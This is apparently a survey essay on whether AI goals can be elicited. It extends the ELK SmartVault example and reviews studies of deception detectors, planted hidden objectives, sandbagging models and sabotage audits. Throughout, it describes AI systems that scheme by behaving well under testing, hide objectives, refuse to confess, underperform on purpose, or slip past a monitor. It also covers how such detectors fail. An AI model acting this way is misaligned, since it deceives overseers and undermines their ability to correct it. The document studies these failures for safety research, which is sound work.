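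Understanding a scene better may not produce any label for a goal. Someone could know where the diamond was at every moment, which doors closed and what each camera recorded, and still not know the vault's goal. Asking the operator doesn't help when the vault makes the plan, because the operator is then the system whose goal is in question. If a person operates the vault instead and reports that they were protecting the picture, the label is correct, but it describes the person's goal rather than the vault's.

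### A thousand scenes

In an invented example, the developers collect 1,000 scenes from the vault and inspect the pedestal, test the diamond and check every lens in each one until they know everything that happened. This gives them 1,000 correct labels for "Is the diamond there?", some yes and some no.

They also want to label the question "Is the system protecting the diamond or its picture?" In 990 of the scenes, the same action serves both goals. For instance, when a man with a crowbar walks towards the pedestal, shutting the doors keeps the diamond both in place and on the screen. These scenes provide no evidence about which goal the system has.

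In the other 10 scenes, a robber has put a photograph over the lens and is leaving with the diamond. The vault can drop a steel gate, which will trap him but shake the photograph loose, so that the screen shows an empty pedestal until morning. A vault that protects the diamond should drop the gate, and one that protects the picture on the screen should let him go. Suppose the vault drops the gate all ten times. That doesn't settle the label, because a vault that protects the picture might also drop the gate to keep its developers' trust if it knows they are watching.

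Some made-up probabilities show how much the ten scenes are worth. Suppose that the developers start with these beliefs:

- There is a 50% chance that the vault protects the diamond.
- There is a 25% chance that it protects the picture and doesn't suspect a test.
- There is a 25% chance that it protects the picture and does suspect a test.

An unsuspecting vault that protects the picture would drop the gate by mistake one time in ten, and the other two kinds would always drop it. After one dropped gate, the probability that the vault protects the diamond rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.025 + 0.25), or about 65%. After ten it is 67%, and it would be the same after ten thousand. The scenes quickly rule out a vault that acts openly on the wrong goal, but not one that hides the wrong goal by behaving well.

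The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the general problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can't safely give a powerful system a real chance to take control to see whether it would refuse, so they have to rely on tests that are safe to run. A scheming system tries to behave just as a system with safe motivations would, and if it does this well enough, developers will struggle to identify it from behavioural tests alone.

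Carlsmith is nevertheless optimistic about how much behavioural testing can achieve in other cases. Developers can run an AI system on an enormous variety of safe inputs, find the ones where it behaves badly, and vary them until they isolate the cause. Nobody can study a person so thoroughly. Tests like these could expose the unsuspecting vault. To expose the suspicious one, developers would need scenes it couldn't distinguish from real robberies, and would have to make sure it wasn't hiding its ability to tell the difference.

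The goal labels also have a defect unrelated to deception. The diamond is present in some scenes and absent in others, so a reporter has to find something that varies with the answer. But if the vault has one learned final goal, the right answer to the goal question is the same in all 1,000 scenes, and a reporter could match every label by always answering "the diamond" without consulting the network. To get labels that vary, the developers would need many systems with different known goals, which is one reason researchers plant goals in models.

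The available labels may also not include the system's actual goal. A network that forecasts camera footage has to keep track of doors and diamonds, so it probably represents something close to what people mean by those words. Its goal is under less pressure to match a human concept. The vault's AI might be protecting some third thing that coincided with both the diamond and its picture throughout training, and that nobody has thought to ask about.

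### A reporter that states the expected goal

For goals, the counterpart of the human simulator is a reporter that outputs whatever goal the developers expect the vault to have. They base this expectation on what they built the vault to do and what they have seen it do. Because the developers write the labels, every label is the goal that a well-informed developer would infer from this evidence. A reporter that always outputs that goal therefore fits the training data perfectly.

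Three vaults that face the ten revealing scenes show where this reporter goes wrong:

| The vault's goal | What it does | Developers' label | Accurate reporter | Reporter of the expected goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond | Drops the gate | Diamond | Diamond | Diamond |
| The picture, and it suspects nothing | Lets the robber go | Picture | Picture | Picture |
| The picture, and it suspects a test | Drops the gate | Diamond | Picture | Diamond |

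Adding easy cases doesn't make training favor the accurate reporter. A case is easy when the developers are confident of the answer, and its label is the goal they expect. If they are right, both reporters match the label. If they are wrong, as in the last row, the accurate reporter gets the higher loss, and training favors the other one.

In ELK, mistaken labels also favour the human simulator, but the developers can avoid most of them by using only scenes they fully understand. This doesn't help in the last row of the table, because the developers know every fact about the robbery and still write down the wrong goal.

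Penalties on complexity and computing time, which offered some hope in ELK, may also backfire. With a single vault, a reporter that states the goal the developers expect can always give the same answer. Both penalties would favour it because it is simpler and faster than any reporter that examines the network. With many systems and many goals, it would have to model what the developers expect in each case, much as the human simulator does, and the penalties might become useful again.

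### Goals that are easy to label

A defender of the reduction could reply that goals have easy cases too. People know what instructions a system was given, they understand some simple agents completely, and they can read the reasoning that many models write before acting. If a reporter can generalise from obvious thefts to subtle ones, perhaps it can also generalise from obvious goals to hidden ones.

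Developers can easily get plenty of labels for the instructed goal, because each instruction states it. But a reporter could match these labels by copying the instruction, without finding out whether the vault was acting on it. The instruction is also a good label for the vault's current plan as long as the vault does what it was told. To label cases where it doesn't, the developers would have to infer the plan from something else.

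People can label a simple agent's goal without relying on its behaviour, because they can work out from its code what its search is for. A reporter trained on such agents might fail on a large network that holds its goals in a different form. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, illustrate how different the form can be with a chess program that may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without containing any feature that represents a discovered attack. Its search may find each of these moves separately.

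Written reasoning is the most useful of the three sources. If the vault writes that it will restart a camera to get a clean picture, the developers have a fairly clear label for its current plan. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models, because when a model writes that it intends to deceive someone, it is usually clear how to label what it does next.

However, if researchers used only written reasoning as evidence, they would label all unwritten deception as honest. A detector trained on those labels might learn only to recognise talk about deception. Smith and colleagues expect that future models may be able to plan a deception without writing it down, write their reasoning in code, or reason in a form that isn't language at all. Carlsmith adds that written reasoning already often fails to reflect what drives a model's behaviour. He compares a transparent AI system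 to a corporation whose staff have to put their plans in memos. The memos help outsiders only if they describe what the corporation is acting on.

Behavioural goals are even easier to label, because the record of 1,000 scenes is the right evidence for them whether or not the vault's behaviour was staged.

The reply therefore works for instructed goals, behavioural goals and many current plans. It works for a learned final goal only if people can read the goal in the system's code or the system states it honestly in its reasoning. Training on the other kinds of goal could mislead developers, because a reporter that had learned to name the current plan would describe that plan correctly when asked for the final goal.

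### Why trustworthy examples of deception are scarce

Researchers working on deception detectors have already encountered this shortage. These detectors are methods for recognising when an AI system is being strategically deceptive, meaning that it is trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To label an example, researchers therefore have to know what the model believed and what it was trying to do. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main obstacle to progress is a lack of examples that anyone can label with confidence.

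One difficulty is distinguishing a strategy from a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. The model summarised each application, and a second copy of it made the decision from the summary. Training rewarded the model for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been hiding information on purpose, or it may just have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for those applicants. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but say that finding out would take further investigation.

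Role-play also makes it hard to label a model's answers as honest or dishonest. In one test of honesty, the prompt tells a model that it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, that there has been an incident, and that the President is asking whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the facility was secure, but it wrote the reply as a scene in a story and described the agent's posture and voice. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to write prompts like those in the test, it often named AI safety researchers or engineers, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. The test would label the reply dishonest. The character is being dishonest, but the model may not be, because it may have been writing fiction for someone it took to be a researcher.

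A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had great difficulty getting Gemini to say otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, so "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake. By contrast, after most prompts from the honesty test, Gemini gave its real identity as soon as they told it to stop role-playing.

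Smith and colleagues compare language models with animals to explain why these ambiguities are so hard to resolve. We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. Biologists can be fairly sure that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, so its actions provide evidence of its beliefs. Researchers are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires, and many combinations of the two fit the same actions.

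Some of these questions may not have a precise answer. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who says they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether the person believes it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket. Similarly, if nothing has ever made a vault treat the diamond and the picture differently, there may be no fact about which one it protects, and so no correct label for the developers to find.

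Smith and colleagues don't think the problem is hopeless, since biologists have documented strategic deception in some animals. They see promise in studying AI agents that act in the world, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. But realistic settings also allow more innocent explanations for what an agent does. Training a belief into a model leaves much the same problem, because researchers then have to check that the model really acquired it.

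### Fitting a network to any labels

Even if the developers had 1,000 correct labels about goals, the labels would determine only what the reporter should answer, not which part of the network it should read to find the answer.

Mathematical logic has a similar problem. A sentence such as "the diamond is in the vault" is true or false only under an interpretation, which specifies what each word refers to. Any consistent set of sentences in standard logic has an interpretation that makes them all true, so truth under some interpretation is easy to achieve. A reporter in effect interprets the network by matching "diamond" to one pattern of activity and "vault" to another. Training searches for a matching that makes the labels true, and a large network contains many patterns to choose from. Speakers of both languages can correct a translator's mistakes, but the network provides no such correction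 when a matching misidentifies what its patterns represent.

In both problems, a reporter might match a label to the wrong pattern. In ELK, it might match "diamond" to a pattern that merely coincides with diamonds in the training scenes. New scenes can reveal this mistake, because very few things accompany a diamond in all circumstances. But when the goal label is the same in every scene, new scenes can't reveal that a reporter has matched "goal" to the wrong pattern.

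Interpretability researchers try to rule out false matches by changing a pattern and checking that the network's behaviour changes as they expect. In a common version of this test, they propose an algorithm the network might be running and look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. If changing a variable through the map has the same effect as changing it in the algorithm, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be, then under fairly mild assumptions any network that solves a task will pass this test for any algorithm that solves it.

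They also ran the test on untrained language models with random weights. The task was to read a sentence about two people and work out which of them was receiving something from the other. The models couldn't do it, but with a complicated enough map they passed the test for an algorithm that could. The proof shows only that a suitable map exists. It doesn't guarantee that anyone could find the map from limited data or that the map would work on new inputs.

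Simpler maps reduce this danger but don't remove it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman are". Using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found a feature in a small language model that seemed to implement the rule, and changing the feature changed the verb as the rule predicted. The map had combined two directions in the model's activations, one that distinguished the subjects by gender and one that controlled the verb's number, although the model did not normally use the first to set the second.

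The same could happen with a goal. A map might combine a pattern that registers whether the diamond is on its pedestal and a pattern that controls the gate into one feature. Researchers who changed the combined feature would see the gate move and might conclude they had found the goal of protecting the diamond. Yet the first pattern might never affect how the vault operates the gate.

Researchers might catch such a mistake by removing the part of the activations that contains the feature and checking whether the model still performs the task. Sutter and colleagues did this with a more plausible feature in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which appeared to carry the one when the model added two-digit numbers. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the feature apparently wasn't necessary for addition. This is strong evidence but not proof, because a network can sometimes compensate for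 a removed part.

To run the same check on a goal, researchers would need to know which scenes the goal makes a difference in. For the diamond and its picture, these are the ten scenes with the photograph, where a suspicious vault AI may be acting for show.

Labels could also come from people who have worked out what the parts of a network do. They might label one part of the vault as comparing plans by how the screen will look, and that label would not depend on how the vault chose to behave. The work could be easier if researchers started early in training, when there is less to understand, and followed each part as the network grows. Carlsmith thinks such methods are still very far from thorough enough for high confidence, and that some of what networks compute may have no explanation people could follow. He also thinks AI labour is especially likely to help interpretability research,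 because its results are comparatively easy to check by experiment.

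## Training on models whose goals were planted

Researchers can get varied goal labels by planting a different goal or habit in each copy of one base model and recording what they planted. They then train a reporter to name each copy's planted goal, and apply the reporter to a model whose goals they don't know.

Suppose the SmartVault's makers train 200 copies of its network, planting a goal in each. Some protect the diamond, some protect the picture, and some keep a corridor lit. The makers then train a reporter to identify each copy's goal, using the planted goals as labels. A reporter that always answered "the diamond" would be wrong about most of the copies. The labels also don't depend on how a vault behaves while people are watching. But a reporter trained this way might not recognise a goal that nobody planted.

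### Introspection adapters and AuditBench

*Introspection Adapters* applies this idea on a large scale. The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, mostly to show one known behaviour each, such as downplaying fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home. For most kinds of behaviour, they instructed a model to show the behaviour, kept the answers that did, and trained a copy on those answers without the instruction. Each copy's label was a first-person description of its behaviour.

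They then trained a single adapter to work with every copy. Let M stand for the base model's weights, Δᵢ for the changes that planted behaviour *i*, and A for the adapter. Training looks for the A that minimises the average of

−log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*; M + Δᵢ + A)

Here *x* is a general question, such as whether the model has any unusual tendencies, and *y*ᵢ is the description of behaviour *i*. M and A are the same for every copy, so the adapter can get all the answers right only by using Δᵢ. In a second stage, the researchers collected reports on copies they had set aside and trained the adapter to produce accurate reports rather than invented ones.

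They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that an overlapping team of researchers had built with different methods. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's interests and a secret wish for users to become emotionally attached. The AuditBench team planted each behaviour by training models on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. The team then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

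An AI agent interviews each model, with or without an extra tool, and makes ten guesses about what the researchers planted. The agent succeeds if any of the ten is right. Sheshadri and colleagues report that it succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with their best tool, which generates many passages of raw text for the model to continue. In *Introspection Adapters*, the agent reached 59% with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Since Sheshadri and colleagues give a higher figure, 58.0%, for the best alternative, the adapter's lead may be very small. This scoring is generous, because an overseer with a real model would not know which of the ten guesses to believe.

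Without the agent, the adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. This is good evidence that reports can carry over to new behaviours and new ways of planting them. The transfer was much weaker in a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. With one training category, 20.5% of its reports on new models from familiar categories were correct, and with seven, 64.4% were. On AuditBench, the share of correct reports rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then stopped improving.

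The mix of training examples also affects what the adapter reports. Adding models that played helpful experts cut the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that training on so many harmless models gave the adapter a prior against harmful behaviour. This resembles the reporter that states the expected goal, except that the expectation now comes from the models used in training.

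The same influence appeared in two models that a red team at the UK's AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag, or underperform on purpose. Human investigators had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of answers described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that did not sandbag. But the details were usually wrong and followed the pattern of the adapter's training set, in which models gave bad answers unless the user supplied a password. As a rough guide, if an overseer thought there was a 10% chance that a model was sandbagging, one such answer would raise that estimate to only about 19%.

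### A hidden objective behind many habits

Most AuditBench labels describe what a model does, not what it is trying to achieve. A 2025 experiment at Anthropic planted something closer to a goal. *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* describes how researchers trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it did so. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, in place of a human rater. Four human teams then investigated the model.

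According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams detected the planted objective without knowing beforehand what it was. The study's techniques included prompting the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and giving it raw text to continue without the chat format. Both can reveal information that a model has been trained to withhold when it answers as an assistant.

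An AI agent later uncovered the objective too. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how the agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then tested the model to check. That habit is only one effect of the objective, and to win, an investigator has to find the aim that connects such habits.

Anthropic rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, starting with documents that described 52 reward-model biases. When asked 100 general questions, the rebuilt model reported 16 of the 52 corresponding behaviours with the introspection adapter and two without it. The 16 included one behaviour it had never been directly trained to show. But even with the adapter, it never reported trying to get high scores from reward models.

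The adapter had learned from examples with one behaviour to report, so naming 16 behaviours is impressive. The same result would be expected from a reporter that had learned to list habits. Applied to a vault, such a reporter might report that the vault restarts its cameras, adjusts the lights and wipes the lens after every break-in, but not that all of this protects the picture.

### Reading activations with another model

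An introspection adapter makes a model describe itself. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) instead train a second copy of the model to answer questions about the first copy's activations. They record the activations while the first copy reads some text, then insert them into the second copy's prompt in place of ordinary words, along with a question in plain language.

The training did not use planted goals. None of its examples, about a million in total, used activations from a fine-tuned model. One task was to answer questions about the instructions a model had received, and the labels came from those instructions. Another was to classify texts, using labels from existing datasets. The third was to guess the words before or after a passage whose activations were recorded, and the text itself supplied the labels.

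Fine-tuned models appeared only in the tests. In one set, 20 models each had to help the user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Other models followed an encoded instruction that they would not reveal, and the oracle identified it 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On two of the three kinds of secret, it did at least as well as the best method that used only prompts.

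Karvonen and colleagues also trained six models to give bad advice on finance, extreme sports or medicine. They gave an oracle the difference between each model's activations before and after this training. An agent that used the oracle's answers scored 2 out of 5 on average, the score for identifying the subject of the bad advice. A higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model itself, though only one of the six showed any misalignment outside the subject it was trained on.

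Information that a model is not currently using seems harder to read. After training models on facts about invented people, Karvonen and colleagues recorded activations from a prompt that contained only a name, then asked the oracle about that person, such as what their favourite food was. With open models, the oracle was right about 14% of the time, although the models themselves could answer more than 80% of such questions. A vault's learned final goal could be similarly hard to read on a quiet night, when the vault may not be using it. The oracle also often guesses wrongly without expressing doubt, because its training didn't teach it to express any.

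### From factual mistakes to hidden objectives

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether training a model to be honest about facts would make it honest about its objectives. This hypothesis is close to the shared-method claim that one technique solves both problems.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school subjects. In half of them the model gave a wrong answer, and in all of them it truthfully said whether its answer had been right. No training example mentioned an objective. The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective in its instructions, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite the cost, or sharing a user's location with an outside address. The instructions told it to keep this objective secret.

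When Li and colleagues asked the untrained model whether it had a hidden objective, it always said no. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted to having one when it did, and almost never claimed one when it didn't. Its F1 score, which is lowered by both missed objectives and false alarms, was 0.98 out of 1. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also gave the model a decoy, an innocent objective that it could admit to instead. On three of the four tasks, they recovered just as many details of the real objective as they had without the decoy.

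In a variation of the experiment that bears directly on ELK, Li and colleagues chose hard questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer, presumably because it believed that answer. Most of the benefit disappeared when they trained the model to correctly call these answers false, and most of it returned when they trained the model to call them true. A habit of reporting its own beliefs therefore seems to be what carried over to the hidden objectives. Correct labels that contradict a model's beliefs could weaken that habit.

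The labels were certain because the goals were instructions that Li and colleagues had written into the prompt. The model reported these instructions whether or not it had managed to carry them out. Confessing also meant disobeying the order to keep quiet, and the training had made the model somewhat less obedient in general. On a separate test, it followed its instructions over a user's conflicting request 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues doubt that reduced obedience was the main cause of the confessions. They also warn that their results may not apply to objectives that a model acquires through training.

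Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, give reason to take that warning seriously. They tested lie detectors on models instructed to lie and on 13 models trained to hide a behaviour, such as doing badly on maths questions in English. They kept only rollouts in which the model's written reasoning clearly referred to the hidden behaviour. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, for which guessing scores 0.5. The three detectors that did not read the reasoning had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models.

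Two of these detectors also failed when Cooney and colleagues used instructions to produce one of the hidden behaviours, so the behaviour itself may have been hard for them to detect. The third, which was trained on models' answers to the question "did you lie?", still scored 0.85 when the behaviour came from instructions. This suggests that training the behaviour into the weights caused its decline.

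Later detectors did much better. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, October 2026) trained probes on about 163,000 conversations, half of which ended in a falsehood that could be recognised from the conversation itself. They then asked models with planted hidden goals whether they had a particular goal, and the models denied it whether or not they had it. On five of eight models, the probes gave the false denial a higher score than the honest one at least 90% of the time. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues.

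This is the best evidence so far for the shared-method claim, since probes trained on ordinary falsehoods could detect lies about goals in the weights. After each denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked the model whether the denial was truthful, and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. This measure separated true from false denials about as well as the best probes did. The model's probabilities therefore contained information that was missing from its answer, which fits the idea of latent knowledge.

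However, the probes only test for goals that someone has already thought of. An owner could ask whether the vault is protecting the picture, but only if they suspected that it might be.

Lie-detection probes also fail when the model does not currently believe that it has the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, but to behave normally with customers on a free plan. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, but only 2% of the same denials to free customers. They suggest that the model takes on a persona with free customers that in some sense believes the denial. A system that pursues a goal only under certain conditions could therefore pass an interview held under other conditions.

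The probes also did little better than chance on the model that hid its ability in maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had this goal when they asked. They show that the score rose from 63% to 93% once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. That is reasonable evidence, but their explanation needs more caution, because if researchers explained every missed goal as a missing belief, no result could count against the probe.

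### Labels from measured changes

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) criticises the use of planted labels. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer-service conversations may weaken the model's refusal of harmful requests without meaning to, so nobody has a description of that change to use as a label.

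They therefore downloaded 213 models that other people had fine-tuned for all sorts of purposes, and tested them on 1,523 harmful prompts in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud. An AI judge rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how far it complied. The label for model *i* in category *c* is the change in the average rating from the base model:

Δ*e*(*i*, *c*) = *e*(*i*, *c*) − *e*(base, *c*)

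If the base model averages 1.8 on cyberattacks and the fine-tuned one averages 2.6, the change is +0.8 and the model has become riskier. Yoshida and colleagues trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither. Their own design reads the base model's computation and the changes from fine-tuning separately. They kept some models and four categories out of the training, and obtained these accuracies, in per cent:

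| New in the test | Base model | Always the commonest training label | Probe | Standard adapter | Their adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3-14B | 64.6 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| Models | Gemma3-12B | 53.7 | 50.9 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Categories | Qwen3-14B | 43.7 | 64.8 | 62.1 | 66.9 |
| Categories | Gemma3-12B | 45.0 | 64.7 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| Both | Qwen3-14B | 48.4 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
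| Both | Gemma3-12B | 51.0 | 47.1 | 43.6 | 51.9 |

The adapters generalized to new categories in familiar models. But when both the model and the category were new, as they usually would be for an auditor, the adapters beat always giving the same answer by about eight points on one base model and by less than one point on the other.

The method makes the labels closer to real use but further from goals. A score for harmful compliance measures what a model does when asked for something harmful, not whether it is pursuing anything, so at most it could support a claim about a behavioural goal. An overseer could also measure the same change directly by running the prompts. There is no such measurement for a learned final goal, as the suspicious vault showed when it dropped the gate.

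### From planted goals to natural ones

Training on planted goals resembles the step from easy to hard questions in ELK, because in both cases a rival rule may fit the training examples equally well. In ELK that rule is the human simulator. Here, one rival is a reporter that describes whatever fine-tuning has changed in the network:

| Origin and content of the vault's goal | Reporter of the goal | Reporter of the change | In the training data |
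|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in a finished network: keep a corridor lit | The corridor | The corridor | Yes |
| Planted in a finished network: protect the picture | The picture | The picture | Yes |
| Arose in the original training: protect the picture | The picture | Nothing | No |

Some evidence suggests that existing reporters partly follow the rival rule. One test of introspection adapters used models that already had an AuditBench behaviour. Other behaviours were then planted on top, and an adapter was trained to report only those. The adapter still revealed the original behaviour in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when that behaviour was added after the adapter's training. On an ordinary base model, many of the adapter's reports described behaviours from its training set that the model did not have, which would make a rare true report hard to recognise.

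Activation oracles are some evidence against the rival rule, since they found secrets in fine-tuned models after being trained only on an unmodified one. But those secrets were planted, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on a single behaviour changes a small, readable part of a network, which may make it easier to audit than one whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely.

Planting a behaviour also usually starts with a written description. Researchers generate examples from it and train the network on them, so the network may end up storing something close to the description. The AuditBench results suggest that this makes the behaviour easier to uncover. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from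 demonstrations and received the stronger training against confessing. The groups differ in both the training data and the strength of the training against confessing, but Sheshadri and colleagues also found that models trained on documents confessed more readily even after training against it. If a network instead developed a goal from being rewarded for good pictures, its training would not have given it a description of that goal to store.

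The way planted examples are selected makes them even easier. Cooney and colleagues point out that to use a model as an example of lying, researchers first have to show that it believes something other than what it says, which is itself a kind of lie detection. The examples can therefore include only beliefs that some method already reveals. This closely resembles ELK, where the training set contains only robberies that people can follow. Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven families of existing planted models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

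In one respect, a reporter trained on planted goals has to generalize further than an ELK reporter. Developers can train an ELK reporter on easy scenes and then ask it about hard scenes in the same vault. A reporter trained on planted goals has to work on a network that has a different goal and may also represent it differently. Researchers can partly test this generalization by leaving whole kinds of behaviour or methods of planting out of the training data, as the AuditBench tests did.

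Tests on behaviour that the researchers did not plant are less common, and they don't yet cover learned final goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried their probes on Chinese models that give false answers to politically sensitive questions. Except on the smallest model, the probes ranked a false answer above a truthful one at least 98% of the time. The researchers did not plant these falsehoods, so the result is evidence that detection can carry over to behaviour that was not planted. But the falsehoods concern public events, and another AI model labelled the answers, which it could check in a way it could not check a goal.

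*Gram* (2026), from Google DeepMind, looks for unplanted sabotage in models' behaviour. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated runs that gave them an incentive to sabotage. The researchers attribute many of these cases to "overeagerness", which led the models to role-play or pursue a task too eagerly. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company openly. The auditors identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. They could check their verdicts against the models' training, whereas the Gemini researchers had to infer the motive from the behaviour. Scoring the answers of a reporter trained on planted goals on such cases would require labels that do not depend on that inference.

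## Whether trusting an honest answer already requires knowing a goal

Anyone who asks a vault's AI system what it is trying to do has to decide whether to believe the answer. A network that has learned to say whatever its evaluators will accept may know its goal and still give a worthless answer. If honesty depends on what the network is aiming at, developers have to know whether it aims to answer honestly before they can use its answers to learn about its other goals. That would reverse the proposed reduction, because eliciting knowledge would depend on knowing a goal.

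*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems that supply the mathematics for this argument. Both concern training a system to answer honestly, and in both the outcome depends on which goal the system acquires.

### Causal influence diagrams

The theorems use causal influence diagrams, which depict situations where an agent makes a choice. Each node is a variable, which can be a fact about the world, one of the agent's decisions, or one of its rewards. An arrow from one node to another means the first affects the second. An arrow into a decision shows information the agent has when it decides.

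One example in the paper is a system that judges whether code is correct. Let *Y* be whether a piece of code really is correct, *D* the system's answer, and *E* the verdict of a human engineer who examines the same code. The reward *U* is 1 if *D* matches *E* and 0 if it doesn't, so arrows run from *D* and *E* to *U*. If the developers can't observe whether the code is correct, they can't base the reward on it directly, so no arrow runs from *Y* to *U*. The truth about the code then affects the reward only through the engineer's verdict.

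Friedl and colleagues model a change of circumstances by replacing the probabilities at some nodes and leaving the rest alone. For instance, the training code might contain only blatant bugs, while later code might contain subtle ones. They call an agent *robustly capable* if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every such change. In another example, a system reports the weather and its wind gauge jams at zero. If a second station checks its answers, a robustly capable system stops repeating the gauge reading and works out the wind from its other measurements.

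### Honest answers and true answers

An answer is *truthful* if it matches the facts, so *D* = *y* is truthful when *Y* = *y*. It is *honest* if it is the answer the system considers most probable, given what it observes. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with football referees. One relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their rare mistakes. Another wrongly believes his linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct report. Both are honest but wrong, the first because he lacked information and the second because he had a bad model of the situation.

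Developers can't see a system's beliefs, so instead of rewarding honesty directly, they can reward true answers to questions they can check. Friedl and colleagues prove that for a capable enough system, rewarding true answers is equivalent to rewarding honesty, provided that the system's observations are enough to settle the question. Its best guess is then always correct, so the honest answers are exactly the true ones. The proof relies on an earlier result by two of Friedl's co-authors, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who showed that an agent that does nearly as well as possible under a wide range of changes must have learned an accurate causal model of its environment.

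This is encouraging for ELK because it suggests that a very capable system will have the knowledge its developers want. But the accurate model covers only the nodes that represent facts about the world. Questions in this framework are about the values of variables, whereas an agent's goal is a utility function, a rule for rating how good each outcome is. The framework provides no direct way to ask an agent about its own goal, and the theorem about accurate models does not show that the agent would know the answer.

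### Goals that training cannot separate

Friedl and colleagues call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if the same ways of acting are best for both in every training situation. The SmartVault's training is ambiguous between protecting the diamond and protecting the picture of it if every theft in training leaves an empty pedestal on the screen, since the same ways of acting are then best for both.

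*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent does as well as possible on the training objective during training, but in new situations competently pursues a different goal and does very badly on the original one. This differs from ordinary incompetence. A vault that operated its doors badly after a power cut would have lost some of its ability, whereas one that skilfully hung a photograph in front of the lens would have kept its ability and used it for the wrong goal.

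The paper's central lemma assumes that training may produce any agent that performs optimally in the training situations. Under this assumption, training may produce an agent that misgeneralises if the training situations are ambiguous between the intended goal *U* and another goal *Ũ*, and if, in some situation outside training, everything that is best for *Ũ* is very bad for *U*.

To prove this, consider an agent that pursues *Ũ* perfectly in every situation. In training, its actions are best for *Ũ* and therefore, because of the ambiguity, also best for *U*. The agent is optimal by the developers' own measure, so training may produce it. Outside training, it does very badly by *U* in at least one situation, and nothing in the rewards or its behaviour during training indicated that it would.

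### The two theorems

To apply the lemma to answering questions, let *U* reward the system for giving the answer most likely to be true, and *Ũ* reward it for agreeing with the engineer. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that agrees with the engineer an *evaluation simulator*. This generalizes the human simulator, since the evaluator could also be another AI system or an automatic test.

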